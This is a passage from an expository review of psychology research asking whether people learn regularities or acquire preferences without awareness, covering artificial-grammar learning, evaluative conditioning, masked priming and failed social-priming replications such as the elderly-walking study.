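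Eye and hand movements add noise to search times, so the comparison may underestimate the knowledge guiding a search. Meyen and colleagues reply that anyone who claims unconscious knowledge has to demonstrate it. That is reasonable, but the lack of an advantage doesn't show that the learning was conscious either. Above-chance recognition doesn't prove awareness because, as Perruchet notes, people may pick out a familiar item when it is slightly easier to perceive, without remembering it.

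### Asking people what they think they know

Many researchers who believe in unconscious knowledge prefer subjective measures, which rely on people's reports about their own state of mind. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues proposed two in 1995. Knowledge counts as unconscious under the guessing criterion if people are right more often than chance when they say they are guessing. It counts as unconscious under the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

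An artificial grammar experiment met the zero-correlation criterion when participants rated their confidence on a scale from 50 to 100. Tunney and Shanks got the same result with that scale, but when they offered only two levels of confidence, participants were consistently more confident in their correct answers. Perruchet concluded in 2008 that no known procedure reproducibly satisfied either criterion.

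Dienes and Scott have since distinguished structural knowledge, which is knowledge of the regularity itself (such as which letters can follow an X), from judgement knowledge, which is knowledge of whether a particular string fits. A person might be conscious of either. A native speaker can be certain that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say what is wrong with it, so the judgement knowledge is conscious but the structural knowledge is not. If this distinction is right, then people being more confident when they are more accurate shows only that their judgement knowledge is conscious, and they may still be unaware of the regularity.

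*Unconscious knowledge of rewards guides instrumental behaviors via conscious judgments* (Jurchiș, 2022) used this distinction to test whether an unconsciously learned grammar can guide people's choices. In an online experiment, 211 participants memorised letter strings one at a time and then picked each one out from a pair. Unknown to them, the strings came from two grammars. Correct answers earned a point and a pleasant picture if the string came from one grammar, and nothing if it came from the other.

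Participants then made 20 choices between new strings, one from each grammar, trying to pick the one that would earn a reward. After each choice they reported whether it was a guess, an intuition, a feeling of familiarity, a rule or a memory. To make the test sensitive, the instructions told them to report a rule or memory even if it was incomplete or they were unsure of it. Chance performance was 50%.

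| Reported basis of the choice | Share of choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 16% | 48.7% |
| Intuition or familiarity | 53% | 54.1% |
| Rule or memory | 31% | 52.7% |

Only choices based on intuition or familiarity were reliably better than chance. Jurchiș concludes that people had unconscious structural knowledge of the grammars, but that this knowledge guided their choices only when it produced a conscious judgement about which string to pick.

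The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. The evidence that guesses were at chance fell just short of the study's own threshold, and the direct comparison between guesses and intuitions was unplanned and not quite significant. The effects are also small. People scored 58% when one grammar earned the rewards and 49% when the other did, which suggests that they preferred the first grammar regardless of reward. If preference and learning add together, preference accounts for about 4.5 percentage points and learning for about 3.5. As with all subjective measures, people may also report using intuition when they have partly noticed a letter pair.

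### Evidence from amnesia

Knowlton and colleagues reported in 1992 that patients with amnesia were as good as healthy people at judging whether new strings followed an artificial grammar, but were very poor at recognising the strings they had studied. Shanks and St. John accept that an insensitive recognition test can't explain this difference, because it would have lowered healthy people's recognition scores too.

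They argue instead that the patients have trouble remembering the learning session, which is different from having been unaware of the pattern during it. A patient might forget a session in which a tone preceded a shock but still say, if asked, that the tone makes a shock seem likely. In another experiment, patients became faster at a repeating sequence but could not report it, and the researchers did not follow up with a more sensitive test. Amnesic patients also do not always learn as well as healthy people. Perruchet cites studies in which they did worse on more complex tasks.

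Paul Reber (2013), a different researcher from Arthur Reber, notes that defining a form of memory by the absence of awareness requires researchers to prove a negative, which is a persistent difficulty. Neuroscientists can avoid this by defining memory systems anatomically. Declarative memory is then whatever memory depends on the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and all other memory is nondeclarative. This definition is precise, but Reber acknowledges that it doesn't directly explain how the systems work differently. It also doesn't settle whether people are aware of what they learn.

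### What is secure and what is not

Learning without any awareness has not been established. General anaesthesia should provide a clear test, since a fully unconscious patient is aware of nothing. In one study, anaesthetised patients heard word pairs about 67 times. Afterwards they could not recall or recognise the pairs, but when they heard the first word of a pair, they were more likely to come up with the second than if they had not heard the pair before. Another team repeated the procedure with a different anaesthetic and found no such effect. In 1994, Shanks and St. John counted about as many negative results as positive ones in research on learning under anaesthesia, and some of the positive results may have come from patients who were partly conscious. The experiments with faint motion remain a better candidate for learning without awareness, but they concerned perception, not knowledge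 of a regularity.

No one has shown that awareness is always necessary, either. Perruchet considers this just as hard to prove, because a sensitive test such as recognition may also pick up unconscious influences.

Good evidence supports two weaker claims. People often cannot describe everything that guides their performance, and even Shanks and St. John accept that many experiments have shown this. People also learn regularities without intending to, and what they learn can affect their behaviour without their deciding to use it.

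Vinter and Perruchet showed this with drawing. Adults tend to draw a circle clockwise if they start in its lower half and anticlockwise if they start in its upper half. The experimenters guided participants through drawings that reversed this relationship, and the participants' free drawings changed for a long time afterwards. Some participants may have noticed the reversal, but noticing it gave them no reason to draw differently later. The drawing task is closer to trait absorption than sorting letter strings is, because the training changed a habit that nobody had asked the participants to change.

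## Can people come to like or dislike something without noticing why?

A preference is one kind of trait, and psychologists usually create new preferences in the lab through evaluative conditioning. Typically, a person sees one unfamiliar brand logo several times beside pleasant pictures and another beside unpleasant ones, then rates both logos. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, which means the pairing shifted liking by about half a standard deviation.

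The change can last for days or weeks. It tends to persist until the logo appears with unpleasant things, or until the person changes their mind about the pleasant thing itself.

Researchers generally accept all of this but disagree about whether people have to notice the pairing. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects in people who knew which things had appeared together, but that leaves open whether a smaller effect occurs in people who did not know.

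### Association, reasoning or memory

According to the oldest account, repeatedly seeing two things together forms a mental link between them, so the logo starts to evoke some of the same feeling as the picture. The link forms automatically and contains no information about how the two things are related.

Olson and Fazio favour an explanation called implicit misattribution. In this account, a pleasant picture shown with a logo produces a brief good feeling, and the person mistakes the logo for its source. This mistake should be more likely when people don't know where the feeling came from, so awareness of the pairing should reduce the effect.

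Propositional accounts instead explain the liking through beliefs. The person notices that the logo keeps appearing with nice things, forms a belief about why (perhaps that the brand makes people happy) and likes the brand because of that belief. Someone who never noticed the pairing would have no basis for forming the belief.

Stahl and Aust, in *Evaluative Conditioning as Memory-Based Judgment*, propose a simpler explanation, at least for cases that involve no reasoning. People store the individual pairings in memory. When they later rate the logo, they retrieve some of those pairings and base their judgement on them. Dual-process accounts allow for both association and reasoning. In one influential version, conditioning mainly changes people's immediate, unreflective reactions, while reasoning shapes the opinions they express.

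If people can come to like something without noticing why, that would therefore count against the propositional account and in favour of the associative ones. The accounts also differ on whether people's beliefs about how the two things are related should affect their liking.

### The surveillance task

Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published the best-known evidence for conditioning without awareness in 2001. Their participants played a security guard watching a stream of words and pictures, and pressed a key whenever a particular Pokémon, a cartoon creature, appeared. Two other Pokémon that participants didn't have to look for also appeared in the stream, one always beside something pleasant and the other always beside something unpleasant.

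Participants then preferred the figure that had appeared with pleasant things (g = 0.27, where g is nearly the same measure as d), even when Olson and Fazio excluded those who could describe the pairings. By 2020 other publications had cited the experiment more than 700 times, and researchers had used the task to try to change attitudes to alcohol and racial prejudice.

The supporting evidence was weaker than those citations suggest. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, found only ten articles, reporting 23 studies. The pooled effect was g = 0.20. But the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies that found nothing had gone unpublished. A model that allowed for such missing studies fitted the data better and gave an average effect of 0.07, with a confidence interval from just below zero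 to 0.14.

Moran and colleagues then repeated the task with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, including Olson's own. Olson and Fazio approved the procedure and recommended several changes, including less familiar Pokémon, so this was a close but not exact replication. Each participant watched 430 displays of 1.5 seconds, or about 11 minutes in total. Only 40 of the displays contained a critical pair, 20 for each figure. After two unrelated questionnaires, participants made quick choices between images, and ten of these choices included one or both of the critical figures.

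Finally, people answered questions about what they had noticed. Olson and Fazio's criterion used two open questions: whether anything seemed unusual about how the words and pictures appeared, and whether anything was systematic about which ones appeared together. People counted as aware only if they correctly described both pairings.

Moran and colleagues worried that this criterion let too many aware people through, so they planned three more in advance. Two of these criteria used questions adapted from *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies*, by Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek. The percentages below are for the 1,450 people left after the researchers excluded those who made far too many errors in the guard task.

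| Who counted as aware | Share excluded | Effect in everyone else, g (95% interval) | Effect in the aware group, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who correctly described both pairings (Olson and Fazio's criterion) | 7.6% | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.30 |
| People who mentioned any systematic pairing | 30.6% | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.33 |
| People who, on hearing that such pairings might have occurred, said they had noticed them | 47.9% | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 0.24 |
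| People who said so and also identified the right figures | 26.9% | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.37 |

The original result replicated under the original criterion but not under the other three. The effect was small even under the original criterion. If preference scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.12 means that about 55% of people lean towards the figure that appeared with pleasant things, compared with 50% if the pairing had no effect.

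An effect of that size is also hard to detect in a single laboratory. Moran and colleagues calculated that the typical earlier study would have had about a 14% chance of finding it. Yet 48% of those studies reported significant results, which is another sign that nonsignificant ones are missing from the literature.

### Two readings of the same data

Olson and Fazio saw the outcome as "an unqualified replication". The effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories under their criterion, and in at least nine under each of the other criteria. The four estimates in the table didn't differ significantly from one another, so the drop from 0.12 to 0.05 could be due to chance, even though only one of the two figures is significant.

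They also objected that the stricter criteria could exclude the kind of case the researchers were looking for. Someone who has come to like a figure without knowing why may, when asked, guess that it appeared with pleasant things, and would then be counted as aware. Olson and Fazio added that the size of the effect in one procedure is weak evidence about its mechanism. On their account, the effect should be larger when people can more easily mistake the source of a feeling.

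Several researchers who had worked on the replication disagreed. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) point out that comparing the first two estimates is misleading because they come largely from the same people. Everyone who counted as unaware under the second criterion also counted as unaware under the first. The useful comparison is between three separate groups.

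In the first group, 110 people described both pairings correctly, and the effect was 0.31. Another 333 people were partly aware, and the effect for them was 0.36. They mentioned only one of the pairings, mixed up which figure went with what, or noticed pairings without saying that they were pleasant or unpleasant. The remaining 1,007 people reported no pairing, and the effect for them was 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero.

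Olson and Fazio's criterion combines the partly aware people with the unaware ones. Weighting each group's effect by its size gives roughly

(333 × 0.36 + 1,007 × 0.05) / 1,340 ≈ 0.13

That is almost exactly the 0.12 in the table. About 70% of it comes from the partly aware people, who make up only a quarter of the combined group.

Kurdi and colleagues also excluded anyone who counted as aware under any of the four criteria. Among the remaining 665 people, the effect was 0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10. Olson and Fazio's objection weakens this test somewhat, because the test removes people who may simply have guessed correctly. It weakens the comparison of three groups less, because that comparison depended on what people volunteered in their own words before anyone suggested an answer.

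None of this rules out a tiny effect. Kurdi and colleagues decided in advance to count anything smaller than 0.1 as no effect, and their Bayesian analyses mostly favoured no effect in that sense. An effect of 0.05 would fit that definition, and detecting it would take thousands of participants. Still, an effect that small would be a weak basis for an influential theory of how attitudes form, let alone for treatments.

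The measures of awareness were unreliable in any case. If the four criteria differed only in strictness, anyone who met a stricter one should also have met the easier ones, but nearly half of the participants did not fit this pattern. The share of people who mentioned a pairing also ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another, for no obvious reason. As with other awareness tests, when the measure is noisy, some aware people are classified as unaware.

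Because the questions came at the end, a person who noticed a pairing and then forgot it would also count as unaware. So the surveillance task could show at most that people can like something without remembering what it appeared with.

### Hiding the pairing

A more direct approach is to prevent people from noticing the pairing. Researchers have flashed stimuli briefly and masked them, shown them away from the centre of gaze, or given people a second task to occupy their attention. They have also used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep people from becoming aware of an image shown to the other.

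The results have mostly been negative. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023) conclude in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects* that experiments of this kind provide no stable evidence for conditioning without awareness, and Kurdi and colleagues agree. In *Does association formation contribute to evaluative conditioning?*, Bading (2021) includes work with Christoph Stahl on nonsense words hidden by a pattern, in which people's liking for the words changed only if they had perceived them. The experiments on faint motion had different results, but they changed what people could see rather than what they liked.

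In all these methods, hiding a stimulus usually weakens it too. If a hidden picture of a puppy produces hardly any feeling, even the associative account would predict little conditioning. The failures are therefore better evidence that hidden stimuli don't readily change what people like than that conditioning requires awareness.

### What people remember about the pairing

Other researchers leave everything visible and compare the pairings a person remembers with the ones they don't. After the conditioning phase, participants see each logo again and say whether it had appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers classify a participant as aware of a pairing if the answer is correct, and as unaware otherwise.

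With this method, conditioning usually occurs only when people answer correctly. Bar-Anan and colleagues had found something similar in two studies with 1,161 people, where the effect was stronger in people who remembered the pairings more accurately and confidently.

In several experiments, though, the effect reversed for wrong answers, and people preferred the logos that had appeared with unpleasant pictures, which no theory predicts. Ingendahl and colleagues traced part of this reversal to a flaw in the scoring. Experimenters choose pictures that most people find pleasant, but some participants disagree. Someone who is afraid of dogs may remember that a logo appeared with a puppy, dislike the logo for that reason, and answer "unpleasant". The experimenter then marks the answer as wrong and counts the dislike as a reversed effect that occurred without the participant's awareness.

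Such disagreements were common in their experiments. In the second, people's own view of a picture differed from its official classification about 30% of the time. The effect for supposedly unaware pairings was about half a standard deviation in the wrong direction. Rescoring the answers by each person's own opinion of the pictures shrank it to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across four experiments with 502 people, the corrected measure gave no evidence of conditioning without awareness.

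The correction didn't remove the whole problem. When each logo appeared with five different pictures, the effect stayed reversed even after rescoring. Ingendahl and colleagues suspect that people who can't remember a pairing infer it from their feelings, so if they like the logo, they assume it appeared with something pleasant. If so, conditioning that worked will tend to count as aware and conditioning that failed will tend to count as unaware, whatever the person remembers. This is much the same as Olson and Fazio's objection, and it means the method could hide a real effect.

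Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2024), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, tried to avoid this problem by not making people guess. Their screen had two sets of buttons, each marked "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Participants used the first set to report what a logo had appeared with if they felt they remembered it, and the second to say how they felt about the logo if they didn't.

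An earlier procedure asked for the same two-stage decision but offered only one pair of buttons, so researchers had to estimate statistically how often people were remembering. Its results suggested a small conditioning effect without memory. Three experiments that recorded the decision directly found no support for conditioning without a feeling of remembering.

Memory for a pairing can be a recollection or only an intuition, however. *Evaluative conditioning for 'remember', 'intuition', and 'guess' pairing memory judgments*, which Stahl presented at a conference in 2025, reports three studies that separated pairings people said they remembered from those they identified by intuition or by a random guess. The effect was strongest for remembered pairings, weaker for those identified by intuition, and absent for guesses. People were also less accurate about pairings they identified by intuition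 than about those they said they remembered.

That pattern resembles the grammar experiment by Jurchiș described earlier, in which choices based on intuition or familiarity beat chance and guesses did not. A faint memory that doesn't feel like a memory may be enough to change what someone likes. Whether this counts as unconscious depends partly on the definition, but the pattern makes it less likely that conditioning works through a system separate from memory.

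The content of people's memories seems to matter more than how easily they retrieve them. Before rating a brand, participants in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) had to recall either a few or many of the items that had appeared with it. Recalling many felt harder, but in two experiments with 392 people the difficulty had no detectable effect on conditioning. People who found recall easier did show stronger conditioning, perhaps because they remembered the pairings better to begin with.

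### Likings that follow a hidden grammar

Most of these experiments use a simple pairing that an attentive person can easily spot. Jurchiș, Costea and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluative conditioning of artificial grammars*, suggested that this makes such experiments poorly suited to finding unconscious effects. They instead paired pleasant and unpleasant pictures with a regularity that is much harder to work out.

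The 217 participants saw letter strings from two artificial grammars. Strings from one grammar always appeared under pleasant pictures and strings from the other under unpleasant ones. Participants were told to memorise which string went with which picture, but not that the strings followed rules. They then rated new strings, without pictures, on a scale from −5 to 5.

On average, participants preferred new strings from the grammar that had appeared with pleasant pictures by 0.54 points (d = 0.52). Their liking had extended to these strings because of a shared structure that nobody had pointed out.

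To measure awareness, the researchers asked participants after every rating how far they knew what made that string likeable or dislikeable. They counted answers as unconscious if participants had no clue or were more or less guessing without being able to describe the reason, and as conscious if participants thought they knew or definitely knew. The preference was 1.06 points when people gave conscious answers and 0.32 points, still clearly above zero, when they gave unconscious ones.

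Asking after each string is better than asking once at the end, because people have less time to forget. But as with other subjective measures, someone who had partly noticed a letter pair might still choose "more or less guessing". The participants also knew that strings appeared with pictures and had tried to memorise the pairings, so only the grammar was hidden from them.

Amd, in *Valence generalization across non-recurring structures*, raised further problems. Each string had stayed on screen for 7.5 seconds, which left plenty of time to think. Nobody had rated the strings before the conditioning, so people might have preferred one grammar from the start. Because the new strings used the same letters as the old ones, participants might have come to like particular letters without learning anything about how they were arranged.

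Amd therefore ran two modified versions. In the first, 108 students in Fiji rated strings before and after seeing other strings from the same grammars among happy or angry faces. The strings used familiar or Phoenician letters, and each item appeared for 100 to 400 milliseconds. The preference appeared again but was smaller (d = 0.25). Some participants wrote that they had judged the strings by individual letters, as Amd had feared.

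With the shorter exposures, the effect appeared mainly in people who said they had used a strategy, but with the longest it appeared in those who said they hadn't or weren't sure. Each exposure time had only 36 participants, split across three levels of awareness, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

In the second version, 140 adults in the United States saw strings in one alphabet during conditioning and then rated strings in the other. Although no letter appeared in both phases, participants had a small preference for strings built by the grammar that had been paired with happy faces (d = 0.13). This preference appeared at most levels of awareness.

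This makes it hard to argue that people had simply come to like certain letters. But they may not have learned the grammar either. A pattern of repeated letters survives the switch from one alphabet to another, as it did in the older experiments that changed the letters between training and test, and people may have responded to that pattern.

The evidence that participants were unaware is also weaker here than in the original study. Amd asked them only once, at the end, whether they had used a specific strategy. Describing it was optional, and more than half wrote nothing.

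These experiments come closer to trait absorption than any other research on conditioning, because people acquired a preference that followed a structure they mostly couldn't describe. But everyone could see the pictures and faces that produced the feeling.

### Why the relation between the two things matters

A medicine and a germ might both appear beside a picture of a feverish child. If people learned only which things appeared together, they would come to dislike both. But someone who knows that the germ causes fever and the medicine prevents it has reason to dislike the germ and like the medicine.

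People do take into account how paired things are related. In experiments, describing the relation can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. For example, people can come to like something more after it appears with unpleasant things if they believe it prevents those things.

*What Causes What* (Mattavelli, Rougier and Moran, 2026) tested a subtler difference, the direction of cause. Its two preregistered experiments showed 680 participants food brands together with facial expressions. For some people the brand was the cause of the expression, and for others the expression was the cause and the brand the result. The pairs were equally good or bad either way, but a smile is much stronger evidence about a food when the food produced it than when the smile came first.

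Conditioning was indeed stronger when the brand was the cause. In the first experiment, this difference appeared only in people's stated opinions, so participants may have worked out what the experimenters expected and answered accordingly. In the second experiment, which described the expressions as physical comfort or discomfort, the difference also appeared on the Implicit Association Test. That test infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories, and its results are harder to adjust on purpose.

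The indirect measure also matters because some dual-process theorists expect quick, unreflective reactions to follow mere co-occurrence even when considered opinions don't. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman had 1,082 people watch a machine that dispensed rewards. Some objects set the machine off, and others were only present when the rewards came out. Indirect measures of liking reflected which objects caused the rewards.

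These findings fit the view that people form beliefs about what they see, and they are difficult to explain if people form only an automatic link between two things. Such a link could still contribute, since a belief could strengthen or weaken an effect that began with one. The findings show that the same pairings can leave people with different likings depending on how somebody explains them. Inoculation prompting is roughly similar, in that developers change what a language model absorbs from its training examples by adding an instruction that accounts for the unwanted behaviour.

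## Does subliminal priming replicate?

Experiments that hide a pairing have mostly failed to change what people like. Psychologists have claimed other effects from things people don't notice: that an unseen word speeds up the response to a related one, that people can follow an instruction they never saw, that reading words about old age makes students walk more slowly, and that flashing brand names on a screen sells drinks.

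These effects are all often called subliminal priming, but the evidence for them differs greatly. Masked words and numbers affect simple judgements made a fraction of a second later. Many laboratories have found this, although it is less certain that no participants saw the masked items. Unconscious arithmetic and the effects on social behaviour have not replicated in independent tests. In many of the social experiments, the primes weren't subliminal, because participants read them on a page.

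### Masked words and numbers

In a masked priming experiment, a meaningless pattern appears, then the prime for about 40 milliseconds, then usually a second pattern, and finally a visible target that the person has to respond to. In a 1998 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, the target was a number, and participants decided whether it was larger or smaller than 5. A trial was congruent if the hidden and visible numbers called for the same answer, such as a 1 before a 3, and incongruent if they called for different answers, such as a 1 before an 8. People answered faster on congruent trials. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes this effect as very robust because many laboratories have found it with a wide range of stimuli.

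Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people had unconsciously worked out whether the hidden number was larger or smaller than 5. But the hidden numbers also appeared as visible targets, so people could have learned to connect the shape of a "1" with a particular button. When Markus Damian used primes that never appeared as targets, the effect disappeared. Other researchers have since found the effect with entirely new primes, which a learned connection can't explain.

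In 2009, Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, combined 54 studies, eight of them unpublished. In the 23 studies where people sorted targets into categories, the average effect was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.00. They calculated it as

effect size = average slowing on incongruent trials / standard deviation of that slowing across people

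An effect can therefore be large on this scale and still amount to only a few milliseconds. If incongruent primes slowed people by 10 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds, the effect size would be 0.80. The average sample was only 20 people, but a study of that size would detect an effect this consistent more than nine times out of ten.

Damian's explanation seems to be partly right. The average effect was 1.08 for primes that also appeared as targets and 0.57 for primes that did not. It was also much larger when the items came from a small category, such as numbers or months (1.09), than from a large one, such as animals (0.38). So people seem to process some of a masked word's meaning, but practised responses account for a good part of the effect.

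Sean Draine and Anthony Greenwald developed a different method, the response window, which makes people answer before they are ready. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (1996), Greenwald, Draine and Abrams asked students to sort words as pleasant or unpleasant, or first names as male or female. At first, students had to press a key between 383 and 517 milliseconds after the target appeared. Even people trying to be quick usually take 550 to 650 milliseconds, so the students made many mistakes. The primes affected which mistakes they made. Students were more likely to misclassify a pleasant word such as "happy" after a hidden "vomit" than after a hidden "kiss". Van den Bussche and colleagues left out studies that used a response window, so these results are separate evidence for masked priming.

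To check that the priming was unconscious, Greenwald and colleagues also tested how well each student could identify the primes. They then fitted a line to the two scores:

priming = a + b × visibility

The intercept, a, is the priming they would expect in someone who could see nothing of the primes. It was reliably above zero.

With this method, errors in the visibility scores make the line too flat and can push the intercept up. Suppose priming is half of visibility, so a person who sees nothing shows no priming, and average visibility is 1. If measurement error reduces the slope from 0.5 to 0.3, the line still passes through the average priming of 0.5 at that visibility, so the intercept becomes 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which would look like unconscious priming. Klauer, Greenwald and Draine (1998) corrected for this kind of error in Draine and Greenwald's data and still found substantial evidence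 of priming without visibility. Greenwald and Draine (1998) defended the method against two other sets of critics in *Distinguishing Unconscious From Conscious Cognition*.

Greenwald and colleagues also found that the effect of masked primes is extremely brief. Masked primes worked well when the target appeared 67 milliseconds after the prime, but had little effect when the gap was longer than about 100 milliseconds, while visible primes still worked at 400 milliseconds. Visible primes also had less effect just after an incongruent trial, as if people had noticed that the last prime was unhelpful. The effect of masked primes didn't drop after incongruent trials, so they left no detectable memory by the next trial.

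Masked priming is a poor model for acquiring a trait because it makes people readier to say "pleasant" for only a tenth of a second and doesn't give them a lasting preference. The experiments on faint motion did produce lasting changes, but only in what people could see, and only after many repetitions.

### Whether the masked words were really invisible

Researchers usually test whether primes were visible by asking people to identify them at the end of the experiment. If people do no better than chance, the researchers conclude that the primes were subliminal. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) examined this reasoning in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, which looks at studies of grammar where a hidden noun speeds up recognition of another word as a noun. Miguel Vadillo and David Shanks, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier found that many tests of awareness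 in contextual cueing were too small.

Their main example is a set of five experiments by Berkovitch and Dehaene. Masked primes sped up responses by 5 to 17 milliseconds, and all five effects were significant. But each experiment had only 16 to 24 participants. Each measured priming over 240 or 480 masked trials, but visibility over only 40 to 64. In four of the five experiments, people did not identify the primes significantly better than chance, but we would expect that from such short tests even if people could see the primes a little. When Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues pooled the visibility tests from studies of this kind, participants performed above chance.

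Berkovitch and Dehaene had also argued that people who saw the primes better didn't show more priming, but the visibility and priming scores were both so unreliable that a real relationship could easily have gone undetected. Vermeiren and Cleeremans (2012), in *The Validity of d′ Measures*, found that people's visibility scores also changed with the kind of target, how they directed their attention, and the delay before they answered. A score of zero may therefore reflect how the researchers ran the test.

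This casts doubt on whether the priming is subliminal, not on the priming itself, which Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues describe as usually robust. Their review covers only grammar, but small samples and short visibility tests are common elsewhere too. About a third of the categorisation results that Van den Bussche and colleagues combined lacked the standard measure of visibility. Masked priming clearly replicates with stimuli that are very hard to see, but whether it replicates with stimuli that people can't see at all is still open to dispute.

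### Doing sums on an unseen instruction

Sorting a number as large or small is a simple judgement that people practise throughout the experiment, but in 2012 François Ric and Dominique Muller reported a much more surprising effect. Their participants saw a masked instruction, either to add or simply to represent, followed by two masked digits. After another 1.2 seconds, they saw a visible character and had to say whether it was a letter or a digit. If the masked digits were 2 and 3, for example, they recognised a 5 as a digit faster when the hidden instruction had told them to add.

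To produce this result, a person would have to read the instruction without consciously seeing it, remember it, apply it to two unseen digits and keep the answer ready for more than a second. In Greenwald's experiments, masked words had little effect beyond a tenth of that time. The result also conflicts with Dehaene and colleagues' theory that combining information flexibly across several steps requires consciousness.

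Tal and Mudrik tried to replicate the finding in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the methods before they collected any data. Ric and Muller shared their original materials, and Ric was one of the reviewers. The original study's key experiment had 32 participants and 14 trials in each condition. Tal and Mudrik ran two experiments with 126 participants each and three times as many trials.

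In the first, they adjusted the contrast for each person so that the hidden items were as strong as possible without being visible. After each trial, participants rated how much they had seen. They later took two tests, choosing between the real instruction and the other one, and between the real pair of digits and a false pair. The original researchers had asked people to guess the digits out of all possible pairs, which is so difficult that someone who had seen one digit could still fail. They hadn't tested awareness of the instruction.

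Tal and Mudrik found no sign of unconscious addition. Their data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They excluded 143 of the 269 people they tested, many because they could see the hidden items or had too few usable trials. Excluding people this way can create a false impression of unconscious processing, as in the contextual cueing simulation, but it is less likely to explain a null result. The result was also the same when they put 69 of the excluded people back.

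Rating visibility on every trial might have distracted people from the task, so the second experiment dropped the ratings and followed the original procedure closely. This time, people could partly identify the hidden items. For example, they chose the right instruction 58% of the time even on trials when they said they had seen nothing. That should have made an effect easier to find, but there still wasn't one. With both experiments combined, the data were about eight times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

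The experiments don't show which step failed. People might be able to add unseen digits but not follow an unseen instruction. Other researchers have reported evidence that people can do simpler arithmetic unconsciously, but that evidence is also disputed. It includes an influential 2012 paper by Asael Sklar and colleagues, which claimed that people can read sentences and do sums unconsciously. Mudrik's earlier finding that people unconsciously notice when an object doesn't belong in a scene also failed to replicate in larger studies. For now, there is no good reason to believe that people can carry out a flexible, multi-step task on instructions they haven't seen.

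### Words about old age

Social priming experiments typically use a different method. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows gave students sets of scrambled words to rearrange into sentences. Some students' sets included words related to old age. The researchers then secretly timed the students walking down the corridor, and those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly. The students could see every word, but they supposedly didn't notice the theme or its influence on how they walked.

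Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *On the other side of the mirror*, trace much of the later argument to a difference in how cognitive and social psychologists treat awareness. Cognitive psychologists use masked primes to find out what people can process without awareness, so they try to measure awareness carefully. Social psychologists are usually more interested in behaviour, and tend to assume that people are unaware so that they can call the influence automatic.

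The reported effects were very large. *Elderly Priming*, a post on the Replication Index blog, which is highly critical of this research, gives effects of 1.04 standard deviations for the first walking experiment and 0.79 for the second. Each had only 30 participants. If the true effect were 0.42 standard deviations, a study of that size would have about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and two such studies would both reach it about 4% of the time.

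Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the original result.

They then ran a second experiment to test whether the experimenters' expectations mattered. They told five of the ten experimenters that primed participants would walk more slowly, and the other five that they would walk faster. To make this convincing, the first "participant" each experimenter tested was an actor who behaved as predicted. The experimenters also knew which of the 50 real participants had read the old-age words.

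| What the experimenter expected | How the researchers timed the walk | Primed participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared sensors | 6.95 seconds | 6.52 seconds |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 seconds | 6.73 seconds |
| Faster walking | Infrared sensors | 6.07 seconds | 6.01 seconds |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 seconds | 6.43 seconds |

The sensors recorded slower walking only when the experimenter expected it. The stopwatches also recorded faster walking when the experimenter expected it, but the sensors did not. So expectations affected both how people walked and how experimenters timed them.

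Doyen and colleagues concluded that the prime and the expectation had worked together, since expectation alone should also have sped people up in the other group. That conclusion may be too strong for an experiment with ten experimenters and about 25 participants for each expectation. Participants were also partly aware of the theme. When those who had read the old-age words were asked which of four pictures matched what they had read, they chose the elderly person more often than chance.

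Bargh replied that the experimenters in the original study hadn't known which students were primed. If so, their expectations can't explain the 1996 result. But that doesn't explain why the effect was missing from a study with twice as many people as both original experiments combined.

Earlier results had also been disappointing. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral ones and found small, nonsignificant effects of 0.25 and 0.29. They instead emphasized a new finding, that people walked faster after judging a particular elderly person. Replication Index counts several other papers that didn't look like failed replications because they reported the effect only in certain people or conditions. A 2011 study did find a clear effect on walking speed.

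### Seventy attempts to repeat social priming

A single failed replication could be a fluke, so *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 70 close replications of 49 findings. One was the claim that people did better at a trivia quiz after exposure to the word "professor" than after exposure to the words "soccer hooligans". The review left out experiments that only tested whether a prime brings related words to mind, so its results don't apply to the masked priming of words and numbers.

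| Studies | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average effect, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replications with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
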